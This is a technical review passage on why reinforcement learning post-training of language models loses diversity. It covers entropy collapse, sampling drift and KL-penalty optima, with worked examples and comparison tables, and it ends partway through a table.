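The ratio grows exponentially only when the rewards differ and the update is mirror descent. According to the abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper, the logarithm of the ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward. That is true of mirror descent, but not of the equation they analyse.

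Unequal rewards may still be common in practice, because one valid strategy often works more reliably than another. Suppose A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, and the model cannot improve at either. With η = 0.1, mirror descent multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 20 over 100 steps. Training thus suppresses a valid alternative because it fails more often, which raises accuracy but reduces variety. If the model can instead learn to carry out B without mistakes, A's advantage in reward shrinks.

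### When answers share weights

A language model does not have a separate logit for each whole answer. All its answers depend on the same weights, so an update that raises A may also raise B. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the rate of change for the log-probability of a sampled response i as

η Σⱼ Aⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩,

where Aⱼ is the advantage of response j and gⱼ is the gradient of its log-probability. The angle brackets measure how far two gradients point in the same direction. If two correct solutions have similar gradients, training on the common one supports the rare one and slows its decline. If their gradients point in opposite directions, each success of the common solution directly suppresses the rare one.

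Even a correct response can become less likely after the update. A corollary in the same paper covers a group of responses whose gradients all point in broadly similar directions but are much larger for the wrong responses than for the correct ones. The push away from the wrong responses then outweighs the push towards the correct ones, so every response in the group loses probability. The equation for separate answers would have predicted that the correct ones become more likely.

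Sinha and colleagues observed collapse in a small setting. They trained policies to move through a grid and stop at any point. The two-dimensional version had four symmetrical high-reward regions, and the GRPO policy put most of its probability on one of them despite an entropy bonus. It recovered all four when the researchers divided each reward by an estimate of how often the policy reached that outcome. This fits their account of feedback, but the policies learned from finite samples, and sampling errors can also make a policy favor one of several equal regions.

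### How sampling errors accumulate

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two correct answers. In a small sample, one of them will probably appear more often by chance. Training on that sample may move the probabilities from 50:50 to 55:45 or, just as easily, to 45:55. The average of the two outcomes is still 50:50, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.688 nats in both. The next sample comes from the new policy, and nothing pulls that policy back to an even split.

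Huang and colleagues analyse this process in iterative self-distillation, where a model repeatedly samples its own responses and trains to imitate them. It is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which every response earns a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. The expected change in each weight is zero, but any particular sample still moves the weights. They prove that

expected new entropy ≤ old entropy − μη²F/(2n).

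Here n is the number of samples and F measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities respond to its weights. The proof expands the entropy around the current weights. The first-order term disappears because the average movement is zero, which leaves a second-order term that depends on how entropy curves. If entropy curves downwards, movements in opposite directions lower it on average. The strength of this curvature is measured by μ.

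This result does not contradict the theorem of Wang, Xie and colleagues, because the effect scales with the square of the learning rate and their calculation is only first-order. Second-order effects are tiny in one update but can accumulate over many updates if they all have the same sign. Random rewards without clipping can therefore leave entropy unchanged to first order and still reduce it slowly over a long run.

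The theorem requires entropy to be concave, or bend downwards, along every possible update. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but training changes the weights, and entropy can fail to be concave in those. For a choice between two tokens with separate logits, the condition holds only while the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, the same noise raises expected entropy slightly. Park and colleagues' measurements of the leading token showed that language models are more certain than this at most positions. The theorem therefore applies most clearly where several tokens are plausible, such as at the start of a solution, and it does not guarantee that entropy falls at every position.

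### A worked model of two equally good answers

The size of the effect is easier to judge in a model that tracks probabilities directly. Let p be the probability of answer A, with B taking the rest. At each step, the model draws 16 samples and moves a tenth of the way towards the share that are A:

new p = 0.9p + 0.1 × (share of A in 16 samples).

The expected share of A in the sample is p, so on average an update leaves p unchanged. From p = 0.5, even a sample of 16 identical answers moves p only to 0.55 or 0.45. The probability ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, well inside the usual clip range.

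If a model gives one of two answers with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, its diversity is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two responses differ. In a sample of 16 responses, the share giving the first answer has a variance of p(1 − p)/16. When a training step moves p a tenth of the way toward that share, the new p has a variance of 0.01 × p(1 − p)/16. The expected value of p(1 − p) falls by exactly this variance, so each step removes, on average, 1/1,600 of the remaining diversity.

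| Steps | Expected diversity | Typical distance of p from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1,100 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Expected diversity falls by about 6 per cent in 100 steps and halves in about 1,100. Both answers are correct, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent and the reward does not reflect the loss of diversity. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, in which chance alone eventually removes one of two equally useful variants from a small population.

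The time for diversity to halve is proportional to the number of samples and inversely proportional to the square of the step size. With 64 samples instead of 16, it takes about 4,400 steps. With 16 samples and a model that moves a fifth of the way towards the sampled frequencies at each step, it takes about 280. A fifth is the largest step size that keeps every move from p = 0.5 within the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability, so a policy could lose half its expected diversity in 280 steps without the clip acting on the early moves. Later, when one answer's probability has fallen below one third, a batch that happens to contain many copies of it can push its new probability above 1.2 times the old one, and the clip then restricts the rarer answer's recovery.

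These steps count updates on one prompt, and a real run samples each prompt only once per pass over the data. Twenty passes at the original settings would remove 1.2 per cent of the diversity. In the Countdown experiment of Zhou and Li, the share of solutions found fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275, so noise acting on each prompt separately seems too slow to explain the loss. Because prompts share weights, noise could remove diversity faster or slower than this estimate. Updates on other prompts also change the answer to this one, but a habit common to many prompts is sampled far more often per step, which reduces its noise.

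### Rewarding or punishing every response

Huang and colleagues tested their theorem by reversing the sign of the reward, giving every response −1. The theorem predicts that entropy will still fall, because reversing the sign only reverses the direction of each random movement, leaving the average movement at zero and the variance unchanged. This is counterintuitive because the model samples its likely responses most often, so penalizing every sample would seem to raise entropy.

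In the worked model, reversing the sign changes the update to 1.1p − 0.1 × (share of A). This still removes one part in 1,600 of expected diversity, provided both answers are common enough that p stays between 0 and 1. If A is much more common than B, most samples contain few B's, and the reversed update slightly raises both B's probability and the entropy. An occasional sample with many B's lowers both sharply.

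Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K. Entropy often rose from one step to the next, but occasional large drops made it trend downward. They used plain gradient descent without momentum, as the theorem requires, and made two passes over the data. Rewarding likely responses is a poor explanation for the result, because the training did the opposite. However, they used only one seed for each setting, so the result is weak evidence for a claim about averages over random runs.

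Their evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning is less direct. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces sampling noise, and in their comparisons the methods with a baseline consistently lost less entropy while reaching similar rewards on the training set. The same happened in a 1,200-step run on a model with 360 million parameters. The noise explanation predicts this, but some of these methods also change the expected update. GRPO, for example, does so by dividing by the standard deviation. Reduced noise may therefore not explain the whole difference.

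The noise is also smaller in GRPO than in the worked model, because GRPO subtracts a baseline. When all 16 responses are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the policy does not move. At 90 per cent accuracy, subtracting the group mean gives a correct response an advantage of about 0.1 instead of 1, which cuts the variance of the resulting movement to about a hundredth. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is about a third and the variance about a ninth. Noise should therefore matter most on problems the model solves only some of the time.

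Several runs from the same starting model could help to separate noise from feedback. Feedback favours the correct answer that the starting model already gives more often, so runs with different seeds should lose the same alternatives. Noise can make either answer win, and in the worked model each answer's probability of winning equals its starting share, so one that starts at 30 per cent would take over in about three runs out of ten. Sullivan and Koller found that models trained with different seeds had trouble following each other's reasoning. This suggests that chance has some influence on the direction of drift, but they compared wording, not which correct solutions survived.

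## How long runs differ from short ones

Feedback and sampling noise act from the first update, so a long run can lose variety simply because they have more time to act. Training conditions also change over a long run, as prompts repeat, the model learns to solve most of them, and slow-developing faults have time to appear. However, some runs have stayed stable for thousands of steps without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while another lost three quarters of its entropy within 40 steps.

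### What counts as long

Researchers count the length of a run in different ways, and the totals can mislead. *Scaling Up RL*, which describes NVIDIA's training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a project better known as ProRL, mentions stable training "over hundreds of thousands of steps". *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,450 steps for ProRL, which is far more plausible. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or about 500 hours. That allows 12 minutes per step for 2,450 steps but only 18 seconds per step for 100,000, and the model had to write at least 4,096 long responses in every step.

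*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps with a recipe called ScaleRL. The paper describes this run as 3.5 times as long as ProRL, but ProRL made more updates in total because it made four per step and ScaleRL made one.

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries, and one of their runs collapsed within 40 steps. The table compares that run with the three long runs.

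| Run | Steps | Updates per step | Total updates | Passes over the data | Updates × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, first model | 4,380 | 4 | 17,520 | about 66 | 0.018 |
| ProRL | 2,450 | 4 | 9,800 | about 5 to 9 | 0.020 |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 7,400 | 1 | 7,400 | several | 0.004 |
| Text-to-SQL, up to its collapse | 40 | 1 | 40 | less than 1 | 0.00004 |

(ProRL's range depends on whether the count includes prompts that it sampled and then discarded.)

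Which count matters depends on the question. Each step moves the clip's reference point, each update moves the weights, and the number of passes determines how often training reinforces the answers to the same prompt. The last column is a rough ceiling on how far Adam could move any single weight. JustRL's ceiling was more than 400 times that of the text-to-SQL run, but only the text-to-SQL run collapsed, so the amount of movement a recipe permits is a poor predictor of collapse.

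### Repeated prompts and a shrinking signal

In the 20-pass run by Chen and colleagues, the later passes lowered pass@256 and barely raised pass@1. Training increasingly concentrated on problems the model had nearly mastered. The share of training weight on problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 per cent at the start to 64.3 per cent by the end. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72 per cent.

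As accuracy rises, more groups have identical rewards and so provide no learning signal for GRPO. With eight responses per prompt, a problem that the model solves half the time has a 99 per cent chance of producing a group with both correct and incorrect responses. That chance falls to 57 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy and to 8 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy.

When a nearly solved prompt produces a group with both correct and incorrect responses, that group still has a strong effect on the policy. If seven of the eight responses are correct, standard GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The absolute values of these advantages add up to two thirds of the total for a group split four and four, although the model has little left to learn from the prompt.

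A strong model can run short of training signal even when no data is repeated. Kakkar and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter model in a single pass over its data, and typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups it attempted per step contained different rewards. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Magistral*, the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, that groups with identical rewards make gradients smaller and more sensitive to noise.

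Developers respond by changing the data or by sampling more. Rastogi and colleagues moved to harder problems as their model improved. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any prompt that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time, which raised the accuracy the run could eventually reach. BroRL, a continuation of ProRL, sampled 512 responses per prompt. With that many, even a problem the model solves 99 per cent of the time yields both correct and incorrect responses in 99 per cent of groups. BroRL's 191 steps used more tokens than the 3,450 steps before them, by He and colleagues' estimate.

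Which prompts a run repeats may matter more than the repetition itself. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct response in the current sample, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher success rates.

### Diminishing returns

Khatri and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation C. The share of the total possible gain that a run has achieved is

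1 / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where M is the amount of computation that brings half the gain and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their longest run, M was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. The formula gives 93 per cent of the gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore brought about 5 per cent of the gain, at an unchanged learning rate. If updates go on narrowing the policy at anything like their earlier pace, each further point of accuracy costs more variety late in a run than it did at the start.

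Khatri and colleagues were able to forecast the rest of the curve from its first 50,000 GPU-hours. But such a forecast works only if the training recipe stays stable, and several of the recipes they tested did not.

### Faults that appear late

A version of Khatri and colleagues' recipe without the later improvements became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, or roughly 2,300 steps. A GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's did so at about 6,000 GPU-hours. In both runs, the instability came as more and more responses were truncated because they hit the token limit before finishing. Once 10 to 15 per cent of responses were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Khatri and colleagues suggest that truncation leaves fewer usable responses in each batch. Their final recipe interrupts overlong reasoning and makes the model answer, and it kept truncation below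 5 per cent for more than 90 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter run.

A method that performs best in short runs can also fail in longer ones. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that GRPO improved smoothly over the first 100,000 training samples and then levelled off as entropy collapsed. With Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, entropy exploded and performance dropped after 300,000 samples. Clip-Cov had performed best in Yu and colleagues' much shorter runs on a 3-billion-parameter model.

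*STARE* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 5,000 steps. Entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps with the GRPO baseline. When a different method kept entropy near 0.3, accuracy continued to rise and was highest at the final step, so a test that stopped at step 1,000 would have missed the later gains.

Reward can be misleading for a long time. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

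### ProRL, a long run with a weak penalty

ProRL started from a small DeepSeek model that could already write coherent reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It kept a KL penalty but set the coefficient to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in *DeepSeek-R1* and a four-hundredth of that in *DeepSeekMath*. It also clipped probability ratios at 0.8 and 1.4, and sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

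In a separate comparison, *Scaling Up RL* shows that GRPO without a penalty lost entropy sharply early in training and did not regain it. The small penalty reduced this drop in entropy, as did *DAPO*'s wider clip range and an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls too low. Raising the temperature only delayed the drop. The final recipe combined the penalty with a wider clip range, so its stability can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

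ProRL was a sequence of eight runs, and the researchers intervened between them. When they extended the first run with the same settings, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. Training recovered after they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. They did both at once, so it is unclear which helped. The third run ended when responses suddenly became longer, mainly because the model kept repeating its answer and failed to stop. The next two runs penalised this, and the gains were levelling off by the end of them. The researchers then doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32.

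All of this happened in runs that penalized the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, attributes stalled progress to this penalty. According to the survey, the distance from the reference model keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the reward, which takes a few hundred steps in standard training. If so, this problem with long training affects only runs that use the penalty.

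Over the whole project, average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag even on easy puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* tracks average scores rather than pass@k, so it does not show how coverage changed during training. Khatri and colleagues credit ProRL with finding solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. That may be true of some tasks, but on Yang's competition problems ProRL scored slightly lower than its base model when both had 128 attempts.

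### JustRL, a longer run with no penalty

He and colleagues doubted that small models need such an elaborate recipe. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with plain GRPO and kept every setting fixed throughout. They used only a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28, with no KL penalty, entropy bonus or prompt filtering. They trained one model, the same DeepSeek model that ProRL started from, for 4,380 steps and the other for 3,440.

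JustRL raised its first model's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.7 to 54.9 per cent. ProRL-V2, which extended ProRL by 1,000 steps, scored 53.1 per cent and used about twice as many tokens. The comparison somewhat favours JustRL, which trained only on mathematics, while ProRL's data also covered programming, science and puzzles. JustRL's second model, trained with the same settings as the first, rose from 56.7 to 64.3 per cent.

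Entropy in the first run moved between 1.0 and 1.6 in the later steps, with no trend. This is the strongest public counter-example to the idea that a long run without a penalty must end in entropy collapse. Reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent on the training problems. The model was still improving on new problems after about 66 passes, whereas Chen and colleagues' model had stopped improving after five, so the number of passes is not a reliable limit either.

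In long runs by He and colleagues, small changes to the reward made a large difference, but only after about 2,000 steps. When they penalised responses that came close to the token limit, entropy dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6, and accuracy on a 2024 competition levelled off at 50 per cent instead of reaching 55. Adding a more lenient answer checker lowered accuracy to 45 per cent. The length penalty came from *DAPO*, where it had helped, so a setting that is safe in one long run may not be safe in another.

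He and colleagues say that they cannot tell which part of the recipe kept training stable, and that they tested only mathematics at one model size. The run rules out entropy collapse but not mode collapse, because they measured average accuracy rather than pass@k or the number of distinct solutions.

### Larger models without a penalty

Unlike JustRL, ScaleRL uses neither a KL penalty nor PPO's clip. Its loss, CISPO, multiplies each token's gradient by the probability ratio and caps that multiplier, so a token whose ratio exceeds the cap still contributes to the update. The 8-billion-parameter run nevertheless stayed stable for 7,400 updates, as did a 7,100-update run on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that activates only part of its network for each token.

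Entropy fell throughout these runs, as it did in every other experiment Khatri and colleagues report, but accuracy still rose along the predicted curve. They also compared two batch sizes whose entropy was nearly the same at every step. The larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks, so entropy could not have predicted which run would do better. Like JustRL, these experiments tracked accuracy and did not count distinct correct solutions, so they are good evidence against training collapse but not against mode collapse.

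Rastogi and colleagues removed the KL penalty from Magistral's training for much the same reason as *DAPO*, and found that the penalty mainly hindered training. They instead kept entropy steady by adjusting the clip's upper limit by hand, between 1.26 and 1.28. An entropy bonus worked less well because, with the same coefficient, entropy fell when the training data was only mathematics and rose too much when it mixed mathematics and code.

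Magistral Medium's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its scores for calling external functions and following instructions also rose slightly, so training without a penalty had not damaged those abilities. There is weak evidence of narrowing in the smaller Magistral model. Reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy on the same competition from 65.4 to 70.7 per cent, but the accuracy of its most common answer in 64 attempts fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. That fall amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems, and there was no such fall on the following year's problems.

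The largest model in this group, with one trillion parameters, was trained with a KL penalty for only part of its run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a base model and used the penalty to keep the first stage of training stable. They then had the trained policy solve each question several times, kept the shortest correct solution, trimmed it, and trained the original base model on the results. They resumed reinforcement learning from there without the penalty, which they thought would needlessly restrict exploration.

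*Scaling Up RL* argues for the reverse, saying that a penalty may be unnecessary when training starts from a base model but is useful for a model that already reasons well. Neither report compares the two starting points with and without a penalty, so the disagreement is unresolved. Ring-Zero's middle stage also complicates the comparison. Returning to the base model's weights discards the first stage's changes, and keeping one short solution per question could reduce variety before the second stage begins.

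### Collapse within 40 steps

The text-to-SQL experiment of Kakkar and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of a KL penalty. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 in one run without the penalty and in another with a coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Both runs used *DAPO*'s clip range with one update per batch, so clipping would rarely have taken effect.

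Without the penalty, entropy collapsed from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the penalty, entropy fell more slowly, from 0.40 to 0.20, and the model kept learning past step 100. The final model's accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher, or about 32 more correct answers on the 1,534-question test set. The gain is modest, and differences between random seeds could account for some of it.

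Kakkar and colleagues' 31-billion-parameter model had even lower entropy, starting at 0.17 and ending between 0.02 and 0.08. Yet its pass@16 was 76.9 per cent before reinforcement learning and 77.2 per cent after. There was no sign of lost coverage at 16 attempts, although a loss on the hardest questions might appear only with many more attempts.

Verma describes a similarly early failure, in which the entropy of a small search agent collapsed at step 30. Entropy can therefore collapse even in a short run, but a long run does not always cause it to, since JustRL reports 4,380 steps without a collapse.

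### Comparing the runs

| Run | Model size | Length | Ratio limits | KL coefficient | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5B | 2,450 steps, in eight runs | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.0001, with reference resets | fell sharply in a test without the penalty, less with it | large gains, with setbacks between runs |
| JustRL, first model | 1.5B | 4,380 steps | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 1.0 to 1.6, no trend | accuracy from 37.7% to 54.9% |
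| ScaleRL | 8B | 7,400 updates | cap on the multiplier only | 0 | fell throughout | steady gains, close to forecast |
| Magistral Medium | not published | several stages | upper limit 1.26 to 1.28 | 0 | kept steady by hand | competition accuracy from 26.8% to 73.6% |
| Text-to-SQL, no penalty | small Gemma 4 | collapse within 40 steps | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.10 | accuracy stalled |
| Text-to-SQL, with penalty | small Gemma 4 | over 100 steps | 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | 0.40 to 0.20 | 2.09 points better |

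The table shows no simple relation between length, penalty and collapse, but the runs differ in too many ways to rule one out. JustRL and the text-to-SQL run without a penalty have the same ratio limits and learning rate, but they differ in starting model, task, response length, sampling temperature and number of updates per batch. Any of these could explain why only one collapsed. The software matters too. Petrenko and colleagues reversed the entropy trend of a *DAPO* run by changing its numerical precision, an effect as large as many of the differences in the table.

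Comparing early and late checkpoints of a single run would be the cleanest way to study the effect of run length, since everything else could stay fixed. JustRL comes closest to this. Developers usually change the data, the token limit or the clip range during other long runs, often in response to a problem. Chen and colleagues followed pass@k through one run, but only for a single 7-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems.

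Comparisons that change only the penalty tend to be short or to measure only accuracy. The text-to-SQL pair covers little more than the first hundred steps. In *Scaling Up RL*, the comparison of entropy with and without a penalty comes from a separate test, not from repeating the full eight-run project. None of these studies compares the same model after thousands of steps of training with and without a penalty by counting the distinct correct solutions that remain.

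Most public evidence also comes from small models, and Verma points out that most published runs come from the small fraction that worked. A handful of stable long runs show that stability without a penalty is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often such runs fail.

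## What a penalty toward a fixed reference model does

A KL penalty toward a frozen reference model fixes a single best policy, which training reaches if it fully succeeds. A short calculation gives this policy, and it is the same whether the run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. Clipping does not fix a best policy in this way, because it starts afresh at every training step.

### The best policy under the penalty

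Let r(y) be the reward for response y, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β[log G(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]. When this replaces r(y) in J, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

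J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest only when π equals G, so G is the unique best policy.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. The reference model gives a probability of 0.09 to A, 0.01 to B, and a total of 0.90 to wrong answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Accuracy | KL from reference |
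|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 10% | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.768 | 23% | 0.07 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 94% | 1.96 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.8996 | 0.09996 | 0.0004 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

A and B earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and A stays nine times as likely as B in every row. The best policy's divergence from the reference model never exceeds −log 0.10, or 2.30 nats, however weak the penalty is.

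The penalty holds the ratio in place by changing the rewards. Its gradient is the same as if each response's reward were r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so a response's reward falls as it becomes more common than in the reference model. Suppose training has pushed A to 0.98 and B to 0.02. With β = 0.1, the penalty raises B's reward by 0.17 relative to A's, which pulls the policy back toward 9:1. With β = 0.001, the difference is only 0.0017. The plain policy gradient also multiplies this correction by B's probability, so the pull weakens as B gets rarer.

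With any positive KL penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy gives equally good answers the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, but preserving these relative probabilities at the optimum requires no tuning. The size of β does affect how strongly training pulls a policy back once it has strayed.

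### What β means

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, inverts the formula to find the β that gives a chosen accuracy μ when the reference model is right with probability ρ₀:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − ρ₀)/ρ₀).

The best policy reaches 90 per cent accuracy at β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. A single β therefore has very different effects on different problems. With β = 0.23, the best policy reaches about 99 per cent on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but only about 45 per cent on one that it solves once in 100 attempts. Standard GRPO also changes the effective β from prompt to prompt, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

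The penalty coefficients used in reasoning recipes put practically no limit on how accurate the best policy can be. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, the best policy would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts. The penalty may still slow training.

Early work on human preferences chose a target distance instead of a fixed β. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes, a controller raised β whenever the policy's KL divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. A fixed target has its own cost on hard problems. With a budget of 2 nats, a policy can reach 95 per cent accuracy if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time, but only 58 per cent if it is right 1 per cent of the time. (Sullivan and Koller's limit on language drift involved a similar trade-off between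 closeness and reward.)

### Small differences in reward

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model could produce. But that probability can be far too small to matter, and a language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability even without a penalty, so this guarantee adds little.

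GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

log(G(y₁)/G(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference model gives two responses equal probabilities, the one with the higher reward becomes exp(Δr/β) times as likely as the other, where Δr is the difference in reward. A difference of 0.1 with β = 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. With β = 0.001, the factor is about 10⁴³, and a user would never see the slightly worse response. Training with a reward model that scores two good summaries at 0.8 and 0.9 would therefore eliminate the lower-scoring one, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computation.

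In small simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a larger β keeps both responses but also keeps more bad ones. They also built a case with two good regions, where the better one (reward 1.0 against 0.75) was rarer in the reference model. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and the more likely region under the trained policy did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

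When rewards are equal, the last term of the equation is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's imbalance. In the example with A and B, B never makes up more than a tenth of the correct answers, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, since they call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward responses have a high probability. Yu, Li and Wu define mode collapse relative to the model that training started from, and by that standard nothing has collapsed, because the effective number of modes is 1.38 before and after training. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper therefore fits unequal rewards much better than equal ones.

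If the model cannot improve how it carries out its strategies, those that succeed at different rates also earn different rewards on average. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90 and 60 per cent of the time. A penalty coefficient β of 0.01 then makes the more reliable strategy about 10¹³ times as likely as the other.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that good responses end up equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. It then gives every other good response a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer that response is. With β = 0.1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, and the best policy gives A and B the same probability. In the paper's experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, MARA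 improved quality and diversity.

A policy that gave equal probability to every text ending in the right answer would write mostly nonsense, because far more nonsense strings than sensible solutions end that way. Training samples come from the policy, which rarely writes such nonsense, so the method may work well because it never gets close to this theoretical optimum.

### When the model cannot represent the best policy

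Dymetman shows that, when rewards are either 0 or 1, the KL penalty determines which of the policies that are always right is best. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong responses removed. Of the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

The filtered model is hard for a language model to imitate. At each position, it multiplies the reference probability of a token by

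P(correct | text so far and this token) / P(correct | text so far),

where P is the chance that the reference model would go on to a correct answer. To match it, a policy has to know how every possible next token changes those odds. Dymetman cites proofs that, even for some simple checkers, no standard language model can do this exactly. Writing one memorised correct answer is much easier, so Dymetman argues that a weak penalty drives a limited model toward a few such answers.

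A toy experiment illustrates the argument. Each sequence has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35 per cent of the time. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

| β | Most common sequences after training |
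|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Dymetman points out that a policy with the same limits can stay much closer to the filtered model. But the closest such policy, as measured by the KL divergence KL(filtered‖π), is right only 39 per cent of the time. In this example, keeping the variety would have meant losing most of the accuracy.

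The policy's limits explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the further fall to one. To be always right, the policy can pair each middle token with only one first token, which allows three sequences. A policy that divided its probability between 000, 111 and 222 would be just as accurate and closer to the reference model, so it would score higher on the training objective, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman saw similar collapse in an unrestricted policy that could represent the filtered model, and substantially reduced the collapse by starting from a solution with a larger β.

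Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes mode collapse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖target), which standard training implicitly minimises. It penalises a policy heavily for producing responses outside the target but only lightly for missing part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this matters only for inflexible models, since a flexible one can match the target under either direction. Which view is right depends on how flexible language models are in practice, and a policy that remembers one token provides little evidence about that. Dymetman, who also co-wrote *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describes the link between a small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

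### How the best response can nearly disappear

Even a policy that could represent the optimum may take a very long time to reach it. For example, a prompt might have one best response, a second-best response and 20 wrong ones, each with its own logit.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Logit change per unit of learning rate | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.20 | +0.052 | falls |
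| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.096 | rises |
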